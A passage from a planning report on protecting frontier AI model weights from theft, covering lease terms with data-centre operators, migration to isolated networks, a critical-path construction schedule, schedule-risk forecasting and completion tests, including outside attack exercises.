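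Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated from the operator while the chip works on it, could reduce how much a developer has to trust the operator. But the task force found gaps in the protection that commercial AI chips offered in early 2026, so the developer still has to care who has physical access to the servers.

Harris and Harris found that data-centre operators usually take their security requirements from contracts with customers. That makes the contract the developer's main tool. Before it signs or renews a lease, it should ask for:

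- a separate hall and chips that no other customer uses
- approval of everyone who can enter the hall, including repair staff
- its own isolated management network, or at least a full record of what the operator does on the shared one
- custody of failed disks and circuit boards
- permission to install its own limiting device on every line out
- inspections at short notice, and a warning before the operator changes any parts

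The developer has less bargaining power partway through a lease, and an operator may refuse changes that would disturb other customers. The published analyses are also less useful here, because the Foundation for American Innovation limited its study to data centres with one owner and one user. If the operator won't agree to these terms, the developer should keep its most valuable weights elsewhere and plan to leave when the lease ends.

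### A mixed plan

Suppose a developer owns a two-year-old cluster, expects to replace its chips in three years and starts work on 1 November 2026. It could combine the options like this:

1. By the end of January 2027, it limits outgoing data on the old cluster, removes unused access and deletes spare copies of the weights.
2. It starts the specification for a new enclave at once. If the room takes the 15 months of the earlier example, it opens at the start of February 2028. The enclave first stores the weights and runs finished models, which needs far less space than training.
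3. It separates the old cluster's networks during the next long maintenance shutdown, since training will continue there until a larger secure site is ready.
4. It moves research teams to the isolated network one group at a time, starting with those that work directly with the weights.
5. In late 2029, when it replaces the chips, it retires the old cluster or gives it less sensitive work. It buys the new chips with the security features it asked for earlier, and puts them in a secure hall.

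The third step is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose separating the networks costs $10 million, plus $33 million for a 30-day shutdown. If the separation protects the cluster for 30 months, it costs about $1.4 million per month of protection. If the developer waits until the cluster has only six months left, that rises to about $7.2 million, and the developer should probably move the sensitive work out instead.

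Between February 2028 and the opening of the larger site, the plan also leaves a new model's weights outside the enclave until training ends. During training, the old cluster regularly saves checkpoints so that engineers can restart a failed run. As the Foundation for American Innovation points out, each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. A run that saves a one-terabyte checkpoint each day and keeps them all for 90 days leaves 90 copies that a thief could steal. The developer can keep only the latest few on the old cluster, encrypt them, and move any others it needs into the enclave. It may still decide to delay training its most dangerous model until the secure site is ready.

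### Moving the researchers as well as the machines

A secure cluster protects only what is inside it. Only the experiments have to run there, and researchers also keep their methods in chat channels, shared documents and code on their laptops. A thief who reads the chat and the code can learn a new method without breaking into the cluster.

Under the SL5 Standard, any code repository, chat server or computer that holds protected secrets belongs in a Red Zone too. A developer whose secrets are worth more than its weights should move those systems first, even if its old cluster stays in use for a while.

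To move a team to the isolated network, engineers first list every program, dataset and outside service the team uses, including old scripts that people still rely on. They screen the files, copy them to the new network and rebuild whatever depended on the internet. The team then repeats a recent experiment on both networks to check that the results match. Once they match, the team works only on the new network, and engineers make the old copies read-only. After a few weeks without problems, they delete the old copies, including those in backups and on laptops.

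Removing the old copies is the last step, and it is easy to skip because nothing stops working without it. Until it is done, the developer has to defend two places instead of one. Moving the weights into an enclave barely helps against a thief who can find last month's backup on the old cluster.

Managers often underestimate the work of migration. A new cluster has a budget, a builder and an opening date, while the migration is hundreds of small jobs in teams that have other deadlines. Suppose a developer has 20 research teams, and a migration crew takes a month to move each one. Two crews would take ten months. To finish within the six months that the task force allows for activation, the developer needs four crews, and it has to train them before activation begins.

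The middle of the migration may be the riskiest time. If all 20 teams share work with one another, then when ten have moved, 100 of the 190 pairs of teams have one team inside and one outside. Those teams will keep asking for exceptions so they can pass files across the boundary. The developer can reduce these requests by moving teams that work closely together in the same month, and by not starting until it has enough crews to keep the migration going.

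Good tools make the move easier to accept. Harris and Harris recommend investing in software that makes very secure AI research less awkward, and think workable prototypes could be ready within 12 months. A developer can start with the complaints from its pilot groups. If the isolated network has fast code search and a capable assistant on the day a team arrives, the team has much less reason to keep using old laptops.

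## Assemble the schedule, test it and keep it true

Before research teams can move to a secure cluster, the developer needs the building, the chips, the vetted staff and the isolated software. Different departments will probably be responsible for these, and each may have a sensible plan without anyone noticing that one department's work will delay all the others. The developer therefore needs a single schedule that covers all the work until the new cluster is protecting the weights.

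### A full example

The illustrative schedule below covers one secure hall on a site that already has power. Its durations are round numbers, not measurements. The 18 months for construction is the upper end of the typical range for data centres in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The schedule omits quick wins because none of its tasks depends on them, and the developer can start them at once.

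| Task | Must follow | Duration (months) | Earliest start | Latest start | Float (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Write the requirements | – | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Choose the site and design the hall | A | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C. Build the hall | B | 18 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| D. Inspect it | C | 3 | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| E. Order and receive secure accelerators | A | 24 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| F. Install the equipment | D and E | 3 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
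| G. Design the vetting programme | A | 4 | 2 | 13 | 11 |
| H. Vet the first group | G | 9 | 6 | 17 | 11 |
| I. Build the isolated software tools | A | 12 | 2 | 14 | 12 |
| J. Rehearse | H and I | 6 | 15 | 26 | 11 |
| K. Migrate and test by attack | F and J | 4 | 32 | 32 | 0 |

The hall passes inspection at month 29, three months after the accelerators arrive, and installation then takes until month 32. The software is ready at month 14 and the first vetted group at month 15, so the rehearsal runs from month 15 to month 21. Migration needs both the installed accelerators and the rehearsed staff, so it starts at month 32, and the project ends at month 36. The critical path is A-B-C-D-F-K.

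The accelerator order is the longest task in the plan, at 24 months, but it has three months of float, so it isn't on the critical path. That isn't much float for such a long task, since an overrun of one-eighth would use it up. A manager who watched only the tasks with a few days of float would miss this risk.

Vetting and rehearsal share 11 months of float, while the software has 12. The software can run one month late without delaying any other task, and GAO calls that month free float. If the software runs two months late, the rehearsal has to start late too, but the project can still finish on time.

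### Changing one task at a time

Suppose the developer finds an existing building shell that cuts construction from 18 months to 12. The hall is then ready at month 23, but the accelerators still don't arrive until month 26. The project therefore ends at month 33, only three months earlier, although construction is six months shorter. If the shell costs an extra $12 million, the developer pays $4 million for each month gained, not $2 million.

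Now suppose that vetting the first group also takes 18 months instead of nine. The rehearsal can't start until month 24 and ends at month 30, a month after installation. Vetting is now on the critical path, and the project ends at month 34. Under the original plan, with its slower construction, the same nine-month slip in vetting would not have delayed the project, because the rehearsal would still have ended two months before the hall was ready.

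| Plan | Project ends (month) | Critical path | Float on accelerators (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 | A-B-C-D-F-K | 3 |
| Existing shell | 33 | A-E-F-K | 0 |
| Existing shell and slow vetting | 34 | A-G-H-J-K | 1 |
| Original, but site and design take 24 months | 54 | A-B-C-D-F-K | 21 |

The last row is a warning about the site. IT-Online's *ESG, infrastructure constraints put AI progress at risk* (2026) reports research by the analytics company GlobalData on the time between a data centre's announcement and the start of construction. The average was just over two years for projects that broke ground between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, up from about 18 months for those that started between 2020 and mid-2025. The average leaves out projects that haven't started, and most announced projects are still in planning, so the typical wait may be longer.

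An announcement isn't a finished set of requirements, and a single hall is a smaller job than a whole data centre. But the six months in the plan is still realistic only if the developer already has a suitable site with electricity, because the wait for a grid connection in Europe's main data-centre hubs can be seven to ten years.

### The plan against the calendar

If the developer begins in January 2027, the original plan ends in December 2029, 21 months after March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. A project of this length would have had to start by April 2025 to finish by the end of March 2028. Using the existing shell would bring the finish forward only to September 2029.

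By the end of March 2028, the developer would have its first vetted group and its isolated software, and the rehearsal would be about to start. Builders would be seven months into an 18-month job, and the accelerators would be 11 months from delivery. The fast upgrades would have been in place since 2027, including a cut in the number of accounts that can reach the weights, hardware login keys, two-person approval and a limit on outgoing data.

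These protections would make theft harder for criminals and for an insider acting alone, but a leading state could probably still succeed. The developer would be running its most valuable model on the old cluster. It can reduce the risk by putting the vetted group in charge of the weights there immediately and by running the new software on a separated part of the old network. Otherwise it would have to delay the model or accept the risk for 21 months.

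### Why parallel chains finish late

Nobody knows in advance exactly how long construction will take, so giving each task a range of durations is more realistic than the single figure used so far. Suppose construction is equally likely to take 18 or 24 months, and the accelerators are equally likely to take 24 or 30. If the two durations are independent, there are four equally likely outcomes.

| Construction (months) | Accelerators (months) | Installation starts | Project ends |
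|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 24 | Month 29 | Month 36 |
| 18 | 30 | Month 32 | Month 39 |
| 24 | 24 | Month 35 | Month 42 |
| 24 | 30 | Month 35 | Month 42 |

The project ends at month 36 only if both chains are on time, which happens one time in four. Its average length is 39.75 months. Using the average duration of each task, 21 months for construction and 27 for the accelerators, gives an estimate of 39 months, which is too low because installation has to wait for whichever chain finishes later.

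GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives a similar example, in which two chains each have a 60 per cent chance of being on time. The chance that both are on time is 36 per cent, and adding a third such chain reduces the chance that all are on time to 22 per cent. GAO also describes a US Coast Guard ship programme whose managers had listed a single risk, although 57 tasks led directly into the ship's delivery milestone. If each task had an independent 95 per cent chance of being on time, the chance of all 57 being on time would be only about 5 per cent.

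Float reduces this problem. In the example, vetting adds little risk because it would have to run more than 11 months late to delay anything. Chains can also share a cause of delay. If one shortage always made construction and the accelerators late together, the project would be equally likely to end at month 36 or month 42.

A real schedule has too many combinations to list, so planners use a computer to draw a random duration for each task, calculate the finishing date and repeat this thousands of times. They can then choose a date by how sure they want to be of meeting it. In the small example, a developer that wants to be at least 80 per cent sure should plan for month 42, the end of June 2030.

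GAO did this for a hospital that the US Department of Veterans Affairs was building in Las Vegas. It interviewed 14 experts and applied 20 risks to a schedule of 6,098 activities. GAO found that the building was very unlikely to be finished by the contract date of 29 August 2011, and gave even odds of completion by 1 March 2012. The department accepted the building on 14 December 2011, which was late but earlier than at least 90 per cent of the simulated dates. The simulation overestimated the delay, perhaps partly because GAO assumed that nobody would act to reduce the risks, and the department did.

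### How late similar projects finish

A simulation also depends on the ranges people enter, which may be too optimistic. An alternative, called reference class forecasting, is to ignore the details of the plan and look at how late similar projects finished. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019) recommends this method for large construction projects. It blames most delays on optimism and on political pressure to make a project look attractive, rather than on bad weather or difficult ground.

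They measured delays from the decision to build until the project began operating. In the example, the developer decides to build at month 8 and has 28 months to go. The table extends those 28 months by the average overrun for each of several kinds of project.

| Kind of project | Average schedule overrun | The example would end |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 0% | December 2029 |
| Roads | 20% | June 2030 |
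| Hydroelectric dams | 42% | December 2030 |
| Nuclear power | 65% | Mid-2031 |

None of these is a data centre, so the developer has to judge which one a data centre most resembles. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that projects do best when they are fast and modular, and worst when they are slow and unique. Rows of identical racks are modular, but a shielded hall with a new kind of security inspection isn't, at least the first time. The overrun for roads seems a reasonable minimum to assume for a first hall. A developer that needs several halls should build one, correct the design and then build the rest.

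Averages also don't show how late the worst projects run. According to *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), a fifth of nuclear projects took more than twice as long as planned. Ontario's Niagara Tunnel opened 42 months late, even though its tunnelling contract included a 36-week reserve that planners thought gave them 90 per cent certainty.

Recent evidence about data centres is less precise. The data company Sightline Climate forecast that up to half of the projects due in 2026 could be late, Axios reported. TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* cites a Bloomberg report that between a third and a half of those planned in the United States would probably be late or cancelled. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes an analysis of satellite images that found possible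 delays at 40 per cent of AI sites, some of more than three months, although the companies denied it.

The evidence is firmer for QTS, which publishes the status of its projects. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* reports that QTS had announced nearly 5 gigawatts since January 2024, and about a quarter was still under construction despite commitments to open by the end of 2025. These reports suggest that delays are common, but they don't give an average overrun that a planner could use.

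Software projects follow a different pattern. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected data on 5,392 IT projects. The median project came in on budget, but the average cost was 1.8 times the estimate because a few projects went far over budget. One job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

The researchers had schedules for 962 of the projects and found a similar long tail of delays. Their fitted curve implies that, among projects more than 8 per cent late, about a quarter took over twice as long as planned and a tenth took over three times as long. The true figures may be worse, because the sample left out cancelled projects and relied partly on companies willing to share their records.

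If the isolated software in the example took 24 months instead of 12, it would use up all of its float but wouldn't delay the project. If it took 36 months, the project would end a year late. The software therefore needs regular checks even though it has the most float in the plan. GAO also warns against treating float as a reserve for bad luck, because every task in the chain shares it. A developer that wants a reserve should add one openly to the schedule, before the date it promises.

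### Signs that the plan is slipping

At each monthly update, the developer should compare the new critical path with the old one. GAO recommends alerting people whose tasks have just become critical. They may have spent a year hearing that their work could wait.

Counting controls instead of testing them can make a weak system look nearly finished. A developer with 95 of 100 controls installed may still have left the server-management line open. The same control can also mean different things at different companies. For example, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lets each developer decide how sensitive its screening for malicious data should be, and whether people review everything it flags or only a sample. One warning sign is that testers keep getting in as easily as before, even as the number of finished controls rises.

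Some dependencies are harder to see. In the example, the architect may need the accelerators' cooling requirements to finish the design. If the vendor doesn't release those requirements until month 12, construction starts four months late and the project takes 40 months. The accelerators had three months of float in the schedule, but the critical path depended on a document from their vendor.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think links like this may explain the worst IT overruns. They simulated projects with 300 components, about half of them unconnected, and let an overrun in one spread to everything that depended on it. The simulated overruns had the same kind of long tail as the real ones. However, they assumed that each overrun spread at full size, so the simulation shows only that dependencies could cause the pattern.

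Implausibly large float often signals a missing link between tasks. GAO examined the schedule for a US air traffic system and found that 325 of its 481 remaining activities could supposedly slip by more than 1,000 days. Planners who see this should ask each team what it is waiting for and who is waiting for it. They should also list each wait, such as a vendor's review, as a task with an owner, because nobody is responsible for shortening a gap between two tasks.

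A shortage of people can also create hidden dependencies, because the basic method assumes there are enough people for every task. Suppose the same engineers have to help design the hall and build the isolated software. If they finish the hall's design first, the software starts six months late, but the project still takes 36 months. If they finish the software first, the design starts a year late and the project takes 48 months.

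Teams can also use up float too early. If the people designing the vetting programme hear that they have 11 months to spare and start eight months late, they leave only three months of float for the investigators and the rehearsal. The chain has used 73 per cent of its float by the time it has done 21 per cent of its work. A monthly chart of these two percentages would show the problem well before the finish date slips.

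Managers may also report quick wins as progress on the slow work. When a report shows 45 of 60 security tasks complete, the 45 may all be short ones, and the hall's design may be two months late. The warning sign is a completion percentage that rises while the forecast finish date stays the same or gets later. GAO found a related problem at the US immigration service, where officials tracked selected key activities instead of one complete schedule. In one of the underlying schedules, more than 60 per cent of the remaining activities had missing or incomplete links.

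The developer should report quick wins and slow work separately. For quick wins, it can report the remaining exposure to theft, such as the number of accounts that can read the weights. For slow work, it should report the forecast finish date, how much that date has moved since last month, and the float left in each chain.

### Tests of completion

A task is complete when someone outside the team that did it has checked that it works. The developer should write the test before the work starts, while nobody has a reason to make it easier.

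| Task | Weak evidence | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Managers have signed them | An architect and a chip vendor can quote without asking which attackers to plan for |
| Inspection | The builder has certified the walls | Outside inspectors measure the shielding, and guards respond to an unannounced alarm in time |
| Accelerators | The vendor lists the right features | A delivered sample blocks the host from its memory and rejects unsigned code |
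| First vetted group | Twelve people have passed | Two of them cover every shift for a month, including a week when two others are away |
| Isolated software | Engineers have installed the tools | Researchers repeat a recent experiment with no outside connection |
| Migration | Every team has moved | A search finds no protected files on the old network |

A timed activation drill tests whether the pieces work together. The developer can run it with one research team and a dummy file the size of the real weights. An executive gives the order to switch on a day the team doesn't know in advance, and someone starts a clock. Custodians move the file, engineers cut the team's outside connections, and the team completes a normal piece of research under the new rules. The clock stops only after engineers have deleted the old copies.

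The developer should update the schedule with the drill's result. In the earlier migration example, a crew needed a month for each of 20 teams. Seven crews could move everyone in three months, leaving the last month of task K for attack testing. If the drill shows that a team takes six weeks, migration will take 18 weeks and the project will end about a month late. The rehearsal is a good time for the drill because it ends 11 months before migration starts, which leaves time to train more crews. A drill with one team can't prove that the whole company could switch within six months, the task force's aim, so the developer should later repeat it with several teams that share work.

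An outside attack exercise tests whether the protections stop attackers. The developer plants another worthless file in the enclave and hires testers who didn't help build the enclave. The testers succeed if they copy the file or change it without anyone noticing. The developer should also record how long its staff take to detect the testers.

The testers will have far fewer resources than a state. Ten people working for six weeks provide 60 person-weeks, about 1 per cent of what RAND's second-strongest class of attacker could spend with 100 specialists over a year. The developer can partly make up for this by giving the testers the network plans, an employee's account and control of one server, so they can spend their time testing the inner defences instead of getting into the network.

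Passing the exercise still wouldn't prove that the system is at SL5. Even if ten independent attempts all failed, the true success rate for such attempts could be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A successful attempt is more informative, because it identifies a specific weakness that the developer has to fix.

The schedule leaves no time for those repairs. If the testers find a fault at month 36 that takes two months to correct, the project ends at month 38 at the earliest, and the testers then have to try again. The developer should therefore have them attack the isolated software from month 14 and the network as soon as engineers have installed it. The testers would then have only the faults that depend on the finished hall left to look for in the last month.
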